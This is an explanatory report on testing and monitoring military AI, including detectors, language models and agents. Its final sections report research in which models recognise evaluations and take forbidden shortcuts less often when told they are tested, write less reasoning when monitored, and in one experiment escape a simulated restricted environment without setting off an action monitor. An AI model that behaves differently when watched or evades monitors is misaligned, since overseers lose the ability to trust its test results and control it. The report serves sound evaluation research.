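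Australia emphasises accountability. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that its defence policy requires an identifiable officer to answer for the actions and outcomes of each AI-enabled function, and that this accountability cannot be passed to a machine. This is stricter than Britain's requirement of one senior officer per organisation. It gives the accountable officer a strong reason to ask for test results, though the rule itself doesn't specify which ones.

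The main binding duty on weapons, Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, predates all of these texts. It requires the protocol's parties, which include Britain but not the United States, to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. For a weapon that picks its own targets, a lawyer can hardly answer that without knowing how often it mistakes a bus for a launcher. The article doesn't prescribe any tests, so the evidence depends on what the buyer demanded. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, therefore treats procurement as a way for states to carry out their legal duties.

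Some civilian requirements also leave thresholds vague. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) found that British and EU requirements for AI in public services expect testing but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies.

### Civilian standards and their limits in war

British programmes should use civilian standards where they can, and military standards to cover the "military delta", the difference between civilian and military conditions. If the army buys a self-driving lorry designed for motorways, the team must identify how military conditions differ from motorways and test how far performance drops. Four bodies of civilian work are particularly relevant.

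**ISO 21448** covers hazards that arise in road vehicles when nothing has broken, such as when low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to reduce the known hazardous scenarios through design and the unknown hazardous ones through testing. This suits learned models, which can fail even when nothing has broken. But the standard excludes deliberate attacks, and an enemy can cause frequent failures of a kind that would be tolerably rare on a motorway.

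**UL 4600**, an American standard for autonomous products with no human driver, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It gives long lists of what the case should consider and lets the developer set the acceptable level of risk. In principle an army could adopt it almost unchanged, but many civilian safety arguments assume that a vehicle in trouble can stop at the roadside, which may be the most dangerous thing to do in an ambush.

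**ISO/IEC TR 5469** covers AI in functional safety, the discipline of making protective functions work when needed. It sorts AI technology into three classes: AI that existing safety standards can handle, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. The drone's detector would probably fall into the second class at best. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but contains no requirements. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) mentions a related specification for cars, ISO/PAS 8800, which extends data management into safety assurance.

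**Aviation** has the strictest targets. For large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this in flight would take about three billion hours under the no-failure rule. Regulators therefore rely on redundancy and disciplined development, which includes tracing code back to requirements. This tracing doesn't work for machine-learned models, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has proposed "learning assurance", which requires evidence on the data, the training process and the finished model's behaviour across its envelope. In its 2024 guidance, which covers AI that assists or teams up with people, the agency expects developers to freeze a model before use. European civil aviation rules don't apply to military flights, but an air force can use the same method.

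All four either assume that nobody is trying to make the machine fail or leave attacks to separate security standards. They also assume that not deploying is safe. A carmaker can keep a lorry in the garage in fog, but an army may have to send it out because the unit it supplies has run out of ammunition. Civilian evidence is most useful for faults that don't depend on the enemy, such as overheating processors, bad labels or software that crashes on an empty message.

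### The regimes compared

The rules differ most in when they require a new test. British programmes must retest after a model update or a substantial hardware change. In the United States, the programme manager sets the criteria, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that the directive on autonomous weapons doesn't define which model updates are "substantial" enough to need revalidation. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that programmes on the Pentagon's software acquisition route need supplementary guidance, outside the main rules, for much of the AI-specific part of their test plans.

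| Regime | Object tested | Evidence required | Independence of testers | Retest triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (binding on the department) | The whole system with its operators, and the model | Operational and live-fire tests; an independent test dataset for supervised learning | Service test agency outside the programme; the Director oversees listed programmes | Criteria that the programme manager sets |
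| Britain, JSP 936 (binding on the ministry, with tailoring) | The AI across its envelope, within the wider system | Verification and validation, hazard analysis, ethical risk assessment | Separate verification team, possibly the supplier's | Model updates, substantial hardware changes, a new host system |
| NATO principles (political commitment) | AI within defined uses | Testing and assurance, with no set method | Each member decides | None specified; assurance throughout the system's life |
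| ISO 21448 (voluntary unless a contract or law requires it) | A road vehicle's intended function | Analysis and tests of hazardous scenarios | The manufacturer organises the tests | Design changes, hazards found in use |
| UL 4600 (as above) | An autonomous product without a human driver | A safety case | Independent assessor | Changes that affect the safety case |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (advice) | AI in or around a safety function | None; describes methods | None specified | None specified |
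| European aviation guidance (advice) | A machine-learning application and its human interface | Learning assurance, safety assessment, human-factors evidence | The aviation authority reviews the evidence | Changes to the approved design |

These differences matter when allies share equipment. If Britain bought the drone from an American company, the responsible officer in Britain would have to be satisfied that the AI met British policy. A US operational test report would help a great deal, since it would cover real crews and an opposing force. But the Ministry of Defence would still need its own trials, because the US tests would not cover British officers, British data links or the ground where a British unit expected to fight.

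## How long does a test result stay valid after fielding?

A test result stays useful as long as the system version, users and conditions in the field resemble those in the test, so it has no fixed expiry date. The drone's desert results could hold for five years in the same desert, or a bad software update could invalidate them overnight. Engineers use "drift" to mean a change after testing in the data a system receives or in how it behaves.

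### Four reasons a result expires

The environment may change, for example when snow falls or the unit moves to a country with different lorries. Wear on the equipment can have a similar effect, and Kapusta and colleagues list sensor degradation among the sources of drift. A move can also expose a weakness that the trials created. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* describes a system trained on data from many kinds of terrain but validated only in temperate Europe. If its developers keep tuning it to do well there, it may do badly in the tropics even though it was trained on tropical images.

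The enemy may adapt. If launcher crews notice that the drone never finds vehicles under a new kind of net, other brigades will soon use the net too. The drone's success rate can then fall much faster than it would from changes in the weather.

An update to another part of the system can make a test result out of date even if the model doesn't change. Suppose an engineer compresses the video more heavily so it can be sent over a weak data link. The detector runs on the drone, so it works as before, but the officer now sees blurrier pictures and rejects fewer false alerts.

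Users may also change how they work. Officers who opened every picture during the operational test may open only one in five after six months of mostly correct alerts. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found that there is still little research on how people and AI systems influence each other over time. Their report for the US standards agency NIST, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, is based on three workshops and 87 papers.

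### Monitoring step by step

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing requires a monitoring plan and timely detection of data drift but doesn't prescribe a method. For the drone, the work could have five steps.

The log should contain the picture, the detector's version and score, and the officer's response. An hour of video has 108,000 frames, so the drone might keep every alert and a random 1 in 1,000 of the other frames, which is about 108 an hour. People need those other frames to look for launchers the detector missed. If the drones store their logs on board, logs from the most dangerous areas will often be lost when the enemy shoots the drones down.

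Testers can update a reliability estimate by comparing the log with the test conditions. In the earlier invented trial, the drone's reliability was about 77% for an expected mix that was half snow. If 90% of logged missions are now in snow and 5% are in each of the other conditions, the same success rates give a reliability of about 63%. Testers can make this correction without knowing which alerts were right, but it assumes that the success rate within each condition has stayed the same. A new camouflage net would change those rates without showing up in the log.

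Analysts can check a sample of cases, which is easy for alerts but much harder for misses. If one frame in 1,000 contains a launcher and the detector has 80% recall, an analyst has to look through roughly 5,000 unflagged frames to find one miss, which takes about 14 hours at ten seconds per frame. Reviewing the frames that scored just below the alert threshold would probably find misses faster, but it would overlook launchers that the detector scored near zero.

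Participants in the NIST workshops wanted performance baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Rao and colleagues consider how to establish them an open question.

The manual directs testers to support automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. An earlier version helps if the latest update caused the problem. If snow caused it, the old detector may be even worse, and a safer mode might require a second drone to confirm every launcher. Units also need to know that switching to the fallback works. If a programme has no documented procedure for replacing a model, Pomales and Charnetzki advise testers to ask for a demonstration during live testing and to note any risk to the pace of operations.

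### A drift alarm for the drone

One simple alarm is based on the number of alerts that officers reject each day. If officers rejected 30% of alerts in the operational test and a unit gets 200 alerts a day, 60 rejections a day would be normal. If the alerts are independent, the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 6.5. The team could set the alarm's limits two or three standard deviations from 60.

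| | Narrow limits (alarm at 46 or fewer, or 74 or more) | Wide limits (alarm at 40 or fewer, or 80 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms, one unit | 27 days | About a year |
| Average time to notice a rise to 35% | 3 days | 12 days |
| Average time to notice a rise to 40% | 1.2 days | 1.9 days |

If each false alarm takes eight hours to investigate, a force with 20 such units would spend about six hours a day on them with the narrow limits and 25 minutes with the wide ones. Needlessly falling back to the old version does more harm than investigating. In the earlier example, where the new detector finds 40 launchers a month and the old one finds 30, each needless three-day return to the old one misses about one launcher that the new one would have found. An alarm should therefore prompt a quick check before anyone switches versions, unless the possible harm is severe.

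The wide limits seem the better choice because they detect a large change almost as quickly as narrow ones. The team can catch smaller changes by adding an alarm on the weekly total. With limits three standard deviations from the normal 420 rejections, the alarm has about an 85% chance of detecting a rise in the rejection rate to 35% in the first full week, and one unit would get a false alarm about once in seven years.

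Real alerts are not independent, because many come from the same place on the same day. If they arrive in groups of ten with a within-group correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example of grouped passes, the wide daily limits produce a false alarm about every eight or nine days instead of once a year. Setting limits from the day-to-day variation that testers saw is safer than using the formula.

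An alarm also doesn't show why the rejection rate changed. Rejections may rise because the detector has got worse, the enemy has set out decoys or a new officer is more suspicious. They may fall because the detector has improved or the officers have stopped checking. Launchers that the detector misses produce no alerts, so this alarm can't reveal a loss of recall.

### When nobody knows the right answer

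Measuring accuracy directly requires ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of what was there. One paper that Rao and colleagues quote describes correct labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". War makes all three problems worse. Testers can't go behind enemy lines to inspect a vehicle, and a strike may leave too little of it to identify. If confirmation takes 30 days, officers will have handled another 6,000 alerts by then.

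The confirmed cases are also a biased sample, because intelligence staff will mostly investigate alerts that officers believed and that led to strikes. A detector could look accurate in those cases while missing half the launchers.

Several substitutes can fill part of the gap.

| Substitute for ground truth | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replica launchers at known positions | Misses, on the same day | The enemy's launchers may look different |
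| A second analyst who doesn't see the detector's labels | Errors visible in the picture | The same picture may fool both |
| Later images from another sensor | Whether a reported launcher was real | The vehicle may have left |
| Missile launches traced back by radar | Launchers that the drone missed | Covers only launchers that fired |
| Two detector versions run on the same video | Frames on which they disagree | Errors that both versions make |

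The replicas are probably the most useful for a routine check because the unit controls them. Suppose it flies 20 passes over replicas every two weeks and normally gets a detection on 80% of them. An alarm set at 12 or fewer detections would go off falsely in about 3% of checks and catch a fall to 50% about 87% of the time. The unit should move the replicas and change their camouflage to match what the enemy is using.

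### What to retest after a change

Repeating every test after every update is rarely possible. At ten passes a day, the 299 clean passes needed to show 99% reliability take 30 days. If the developer releases a new version every two weeks, each version will be replaced before its test is finished. Programmes therefore have to decide which old results still apply.

A regression test, which reruns old cases on the new version, needs a case-by-case comparison because an average can hide losses. Suppose the old detector finds 900 of 1,000 launchers and the new one finds 920. The new one may have found 50 launchers that the old one missed, but missed 30 that the old one found. If most of those 30 were under nets, the update may make the detector worse for a unit whose enemy uses nets. The manual tells testers to automate regression testing as far as possible and requires test plans to track versions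 of both the data and the models.

Impact analysis works out which parts of the earlier evidence a change could undermine.

| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | Sensible retest |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on snow images | Recall and false alarms everywhere | All stored images, then flights in snow and desert |
| New camera | Detection, position accuracy, timing | Bench tests on the new hardware, then flights |
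| New map symbols | How officers read and check alerts | Trial with officers in a simulated command post |
| Move to a new region | Everything that depends on terrain or vehicles | Local images and flights |

Agreeing in advance on what triggers a retest makes it harder to put off. In its brief on British procurement, CSIS recommends that contracts name the person who decides on retraining and list the conditions that prompt the decision, such as drifting performance, incident reports from operators or a significant change in the environment. Kapusta and colleagues also call for reassessment at regular intervals, which is useful because a trigger works only if somebody notices the change.

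There is no settled definition of a substantial change. CSIS suggests faster approval for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same operational domain, and a full review for a new architecture, a new domain or a different risk profile. This is a workable starting point, but the apparent size of a change is a poor guide to its effects. Retraining on familiar data can alter every parameter in the model, and even changing a single number, the alert threshold, could raise false alarms from 50 to 200 an hour in a system that processes 10,000 images an hour, when the officer can check only 60.

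A better rule would count a change as substantial if it could make a claim in the assurance case false. Under that rule, the new threshold is substantial because it undermines the claim that officers catch false launchers. A routine retraining would stay provisional until the regression results came back.

### A new model behind the same interface

Command software may send questions to a commercial language model through a standard interface, so engineers can replace the model by changing one line of settings. The change is substantial even though the screen looks the same, because the new model may make different mistakes and officers developed their habits using the old one.

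Willingness to guess is a good example. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that measures what models know and whether they recognise gaps in their knowledge. In late 2026 Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, found that Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon guessed least, on only 4% of the questions they could not answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 gave the most correct answers (79%), so the model that knows the most is not necessarily the one that guesses least.

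Suppose officers ask 100 questions about enemy air defences, and two models each answer 70 correctly. On the other 30, the first model guesses 4% of the time, so it gives about one wrong answer and declines to answer the other 29. The second guesses half the time and gives 15 wrong answers. If the second model replaced the first, officers used to answers that were right 98% of the time would be getting answers that were right 82% of the time. A regression test that counted only correct answers would not detect the difference.

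The public test's results don't predict errors in a headquarters, because the test doesn't use military questions and software that supplies the model with documents may reduce guessing. After swapping models, a programme therefore has to measure guessing again with its own questions. It should also repeat the trial with officers and include questions that the system can't answer.

Such swaps may be frequent, especially under the Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 9 September that GPT-6 Astra had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on its two main indices. The model had been deprecated in favour of GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. A tie on an index is weak evidence that two models are interchangeable, since they can make different errors and still reach the same average.

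If the vendor hosts the model and withdraws it, the unit has no earlier version to fall back on. CSIS recommends that vendors give a minimum period of notice before materially changing a service, and that a neutral third party hold a copy of the model's parameters. With enough notice, testers could run the old and new models on the same questions before the switch.

### Change plans for medical devices

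The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with AI that reads medical scans. Manufacturers want to improve their models, but a significant change normally needs a new FDA submission. A December 2022 law lets the FDA authorise a plan for future changes together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan have three parts, which would also suit the drone.

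| Part of the plan | Possible content for the drone |
|---|---|
| Description of the modifications | Retraining on new images from the same camera, for the same vehicles and operating envelope |
| Protocol for making and testing them | At least 80% recall in each terrain and at most one lorry in 1,000 labelled a launcher, on withheld images and the drone's own processor |
| Assessment of their impact | Better recall in snow, against the risk of new errors in the desert or too many alerts for the officers |

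A manufacturer can release an update without a new submission if the plan covers it and it passes the agreed tests. If the update fails or falls outside the plan, the manufacturer will probably need a new submission. The FDA can seek seizure or an injunction if a manufacturer departs from its plan. The guidance also recommends telling users what has changed and how the device now performs. For the drone, that would mean telling officers before their next shift.

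The most valuable feature for armed forces is that everyone agrees on the pass marks before seeing the results, so a programme manager in a hurry can't later decide that 74% recall is close enough.

Another FDA rule guards against slow decline. A manufacturer seeking clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one that has a change plan must use the existing device as it was before any changes under the plan. Military testers could likewise compare each update with the version that went through the operational test. If they compared it only with the previous update and tolerated a loss of one percentage point each time, recall could fall from 80% to 70% over ten updates without any of them failing a test.

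Other parts of the medical approach carry over less well to military systems. Enemies may change their appearance to fool a sensor, which tumours don't do. Hospitals can often check a diagnosis later with a biopsy, but a military may have no equivalent check. The FDA is independent of the manufacturer, while the officials who approve a military update may answer to the same leaders as those who want it quickly. A plan can also cover only changes that somebody foresaw, which excludes most new enemy tactics.

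A military plan therefore also needs an emergency approval route. If the enemy's new nets suddenly hide most launchers, a named officer could approve a hastily retrained detector for one unit after an overnight regression test. The approval should lapse after a few weeks unless the detector has passed the remaining tests, so that the emergency version doesn't become permanent by default.

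## Can language models and AI agents be tested by the same methods?

Many of the methods for testing a detector also work for a language model. A model that summarises drone reports still has to run on the unit's computers, receive the reports in time and produce summaries that a tired officer can understand. Testers also need withheld data, red teams and trials with real crews, as they do for a detector.

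Plans written by a language model or agent are harder to score than the output of an image classifier. Whether a picture contains a launcher has one right answer, but there can be a dozen good plans for searching a valley, and two experienced officers may disagree about which is best. Software testers call the standard that separates acceptable from unacceptable output an oracle, and nobody has a complete one for plans. Testers can write a partial oracle, such as a rule that rejects any plan using more drones than the unit owns, and ask officers to rate the remaining plans.

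An AI agent also takes many steps before it produces anything to score. Suppose an officer tells an agent to find launchers in the valley and prepare options. The agent searches a database, reads three reports, requests a satellite image, hands the flight route to a second agent (a subagent) and adds information it stored yesterday. It proposes the right launcher but never checks the list of protected sites. The agent would get full marks if testers scored only its final answer, so they have to judge the whole sequence of steps, which researchers call the trajectory.

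Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each of 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds 67% of the time. An agent that notices and repairs half its mistakes would succeed 82% of the time. But an early mistake can cause errors in every later step, so testers have to run the whole task because they can't calculate its success rate from single steps.

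### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

Richard and colleagues examined how far existing methods can support confidence in agents for military command. They screened 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They asked what each practice assumes about the system under test and identified eight assumptions, in four groups. They argue that agents weaken all eight. The examples in the table are adapted from their command scenarios.

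| Group | What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | Two troop movements look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| Specifiability | They can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sensors and databases to query |
| Specifiability | The set of connected systems and tools is fixed | An ally's system joins after certification |
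| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Two staffs give the agent the same problem and get different plans |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory grows while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities during the mission |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Subagents produce plans that conflict |
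| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and can stop it in time | Recommendations arrive faster than an officer can check them |

Ordinary version control would not detect changes in an agent's behavior that come from its memory. Suppose the agent infers on Monday that a village is empty because no vehicle has moved there for two days. The officer who takes over on Wednesday sees "empty" on the map, with nothing to show that this was inferred rather than observed. The agent's later plans also depend on that entry. Nobody has changed the software, so no rule requires a new test, although the agent now behaves differently than it did when it was tested.

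A changing objective is hard to test because good and bad changes can look the same. If the agent moves a drone from the northern road to the southern one, testers can't tell from the new flight plan alone whether it responded correctly to a new report or misinterpreted the commander's orders.

Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of the test methods and of agents. They ran no experiments, so their study can't show how often agents fail or how misleading existing tests would be. They reviewed only public documents, and classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the gaps. They also interviewed a dozen experts, chosen partly through personal relationships. The study is most useful as a list of things a test report on an agent needs to justify.

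Whether the assumptions hold also depends on how engineers design the agent. Several would still largely hold for an agent with four fixed tools, no subagents and no memory between tasks. That agent would be less useful, however, because an officer on a new shift would have to explain the situation again. A programme can therefore decide how much flexibility is worth the additional testing.

### When every part passes

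In one of the scenarios, an agent helps plan a campaign. It assigns supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three subagents and combines their answers into courses of action. Each answer can be sound on its own, yet the answers can be based on different timetables or different positions for the same forces.

Suppose the strike subagent plans to send two aircraft from a forward airstrip to hit a launcher at 05:30. The supply subagent plans for a fuel convoy to reach the airstrip at 08:00, by a route that avoids a damaged bridge. The reconnaissance subagent plans to send a drone to confirm the target at 06:30, when the light is good enough. Testers could examine each plan separately and pass all three. But if the plans were carried out together, the aircraft would have no fuel, and the strike would be scheduled an hour before anyone confirmed the target.

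Staff officers used to notice such conflicts when they talked to one another. Richard and colleagues point out that this check disappears when a coordinating agent takes over those conversations. The subagents may also report in ordinary prose, such as "Fuel arrives in the morning," which is true but omits the one fact that matters here.

A programme could require each subagent to list its times, places and units in a fixed format, so that a simple program can check that nothing happens before the things it depends on. This check would catch the fuel problem but miss a conflict over something the format leaves out, such as whether the bridge is open.

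Some experimental evidence indicates that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe alone. In a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who combined two models got unsafe output 43% of the time, while each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The figures don't predict how often a planning system would fail by accident, because the attacker chose the combination to cause harm, but they show that a red team should attack the assembled system as well as its parts.

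### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command". They propose ten narrower claims that an assurance case could include if the methods for supporting them mature. The table lists each claim with a possible source of evidence.

| Claim | What testers would have to show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
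| Bounded envelope | The agent is trustworthy in a stated role and context | Scenarios sampled from that role |
| Correct trajectory | They can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks good | Rules applied to a log of the steps |
| Enforced constraints | Software checks high-consequence actions against rules first | Attempts to make the agent break the rules |
| Discrimination | They can separate a real change in behaviour from random variation | Repeated runs from the same starting point |
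| Diagnosis | They can trace a change to its source and judge whether it was justified | Reruns with one memory altered |
| Correction | A correction reaches everything that relied on the old information in time | A withdrawn report, with a record of who still uses it |
| Composition | They can measure how far the whole departs from what tests of the parts predicted | The same scenarios with agents arranged differently |
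| Interfaces | They can observe and test what agents send each other | Deliberately garbled messages |
| Attribution and propagation | They can find where a failure began and follow its spread | Planted errors |
| Emergence | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the assembled system | Long runs of the whole system, with monitoring |

The first three claims concern specifiability, the next three stability and the last four composability. Richard and colleagues leave out supervisability because it requires experiments with people, and because testers can't judge whether officers rely on an agent too much until they know how well it performs. This is a large gap for military use, since officials usually name the officer as the main safeguard. Testers could start to fill it by running the false-launcher trial with an agent in place of the detector, to see whether automation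 bias is worse when the machine also explains its choice.

### Limiting the role and checking the path

A claim about an agent is testable when it limits the agent's role. "The agent supports planning" is too broad because it covers almost anything. Testers can work out which scenarios to sample and which tools to connect from a claim such as "The agent drafts search plans for up to six drones in one region, using four named databases, and an officer approves every plan." The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose makers declare the weather, roads and speeds in which a car may drive itself. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that a battlefield is harder to describe, because an enemy tries to create situations the description doesn't cover.

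Testers can check the steps an agent took by recording every tool it uses and applying rules to the record. For example, a rule might require the agent to consult the list of protected sites before it proposes a target. Because the rule concerns the order of actions, the result doesn't depend on how the agent words its report, and testers can reuse the rule after a change of model. The rule doesn't check whether the agent drew a sensible conclusion from what it read.

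Some researchers have a second language model read the log of an agent's run and grade it against written criteria, which is much cheaper than asking an officer to read thousands of logs. But Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark with expert labels on which no such judge did well across all types of task. In other work, judges changed their verdicts when researchers reworded the criteria without changing their meaning. Rewriting the agent's reasoning while leaving its actions the same also raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend these judges for exploring results and choosing which runs to examine, not for certifying a system.

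An agent's reasoning might include "I checked the protected sites" when the agent had not, so testers should also collect the database's own record of queries. This record is better evidence, provided engineers have set up the permissions so that the agent can't alter it.

Enforced limits prevent some errors instead of counting them. A checker examines the model's output before it becomes a command to another system and blocks any command that breaks a rule. Like other run-time monitors, it needs a precise rule, such as "don't contact a strike aircraft without an officer's approval". "Follow the commander's intent" is too vague. The checker also doesn't stop a bad recommendation that an officer approves.

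### Variation between runs

To learn whether an agent's behaviour has changed, testers first need to know how much it varies when nothing has changed. They run it many times on the same task with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory, and record how the runs differ.

Suppose a planning agent recommends waiting for a second drone in 6 of 20 runs. A month later, after its memory has grown, it does so in 11 of 20. Chance could easily produce this gap, so the testers can't conclude that anything has changed. If the figures were 30 and 55 out of 100, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The testers would still have to find out whether the agent had learned something useful about the first drone's errors or had become needlessly cautious.

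Many published improvements in agents may be too small to pass such a test. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs. A programme that chose among those designs after running each one once would mostly be choosing by luck.

Replay helps testers find out why an agent's plan changed. They record everything the agent received from its tools during a run, then repeat the run with the recorded answers and alter one item, such as a note from Monday that a village was empty. If the plan changes in most repeats, the note probably matters. The method works only if the recording is complete, and it tests the agent under the recorded conditions, not with the live system. Tracing a memory to its source also requires the software to label each item when the agent stores it, which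 few systems appear to do.

### Evidence with an expiry date

An agent can change without an update, so Richard and colleagues want approvals to have a named owner and to expire under stated conditions. An approval for the planning agent might last 60 days, but end sooner if engineers replace the model, connect a new tool or add a subagent, or if the agent's behaviour moves outside the range that the testers measured.

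A programme can track how much a fielded agent has changed by keeping a frozen copy of the approved version, including its original memory, and giving it a sample of the situations that the fielded agent meets. If the two once agreed on 90% of plans and now agree on 60%, the programme should investigate. The frozen copy may be the one that is wrong, since its memory has not been updated since approval, but it still provides a fixed reference for detecting a slow decline.

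For agents too, nobody has settled how large a change should trigger a new test, and Richard and colleagues call this question a primary unresolved issue. Retesting on a set date or when a tool is added is cruder, but nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived or the tool has been added.

### What testers can use now

Testers can already use some of the proposed methods. They can write down a bounded role for an agent, log its actions and check their order, restrict its tools, repeat runs and set an expiry date. This takes engineering work and computer time but no new science. None of these steps guarantees good judgement, and engineers still have to show that the checkers work under battlefield conditions.

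Testers can use models as judges, alarms for changes in behaviour, and methods for tracing a change to one memory, but they have to validate these tools before relying on them. Many come from recent preprints, and nobody has publicly shown that they work in military command. Telling sensible adaptation from a misunderstanding of orders remains an open problem, as does writing a complete standard for open-ended plans. Until these problems are solved, a programme can leave those judgements to an officer, if the officer has time to make them.

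### Agent Network and the generative AI toolkit

The United States is already building such a system. In June 2026 the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The CDAO leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The project builds on work by Palantir, whose software underpins the Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents. Defense One (2026) reported that concerns persist about the power and governance of software agents.

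The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but the announcement contains no test plan, pass marks or results. Testing may be under way in secret, and an enemy could exploit a published list of weaknesses. The department could still disclose some details at little risk, such as whether independent testers have examined the assembled network, whether the agents keep memories between sessions and what would cause an approval to lapse.

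According to the Department of War, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders remain in charge of every decision. But the agents still choose which sources to search and which options to show. If they present three options and omit the best one, the commander may never know it existed. A test that counted only the bad options officers approved would miss this error. Testers would have to compare the agents' options with those of a separate staff working from the same intelligence.

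The department's manual on testing AI excludes the language models in such a network, but the Pentagon's AI office published a Responsible AI toolkit for generative AI in December 2024. The toolkit is guidance, and its publication doesn't show that any particular programme has used it.

### When a model suspects a test

Unlike a detector, a language model may be able to identify a test from clues in its instructions. Military exercises contain many such clues, including invented countries, positions in round numbers or a headquarters with no messages from the previous week. If the model behaves differently in response to them, the results may not predict its behaviour in the field.

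The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI warned that several properties that help people oversee AI systems were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

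According to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act differently as a result. Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked for a link between this awareness and behavior by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a judge model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size, or of whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without those estimates, testers can't use the 43% figure to correct a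 test score.

Two other experiments measured the effect on behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

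In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. They compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially improved or worsened the results, depending on whether the description was correct.

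The two findings may be compatible. peralice's added line also told the model what the benchmark measured, so it may have had the same effect as a correct description in the OpenAI study. Together, the findings suggest that a model's guess about a test's purpose matters more than whether it suspects it is being tested. For military testers, a score could therefore be too high or too low, and no standard correction would fix it.

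If testers run an agent 300 times without a serious error, and the runs are independent and resemble real use, they can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 1%. But suppose the agent suspected a test in 96% of the runs and would never do so in the field. Only 12 runs would then resemble field conditions, and the testers could be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 22%. This calculation is pessimistic because the agent may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, but the testers need evidence of that before they count all 300 runs.

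Paired runs can supply some of that evidence. Testers give the agent the same problem twice, once with the usual signs of an exercise and once with realistic names, message histories and errors, and compare its actions. They can also let the agent work on live intelligence while officers ignore its advice, then compare its behaviour with its test results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists monitoring in actual use, simulations of deployment and fixed tests. However, a model may still recognise the realistic version as a test, and live work may include few of the situations that matter most.

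Reading the model's reasoning is becoming a less dependable check. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best for a model was problems that would take such a student about six minutes. An agent that can do that much without written reasoning may leave little for a tester to inspect. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

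Checking only the agent's actions has limits too. In another AISI experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% overall. The researchers had switched off its safeguards and told it to escape, so the result measures its ability rather than how often it would try on its own.

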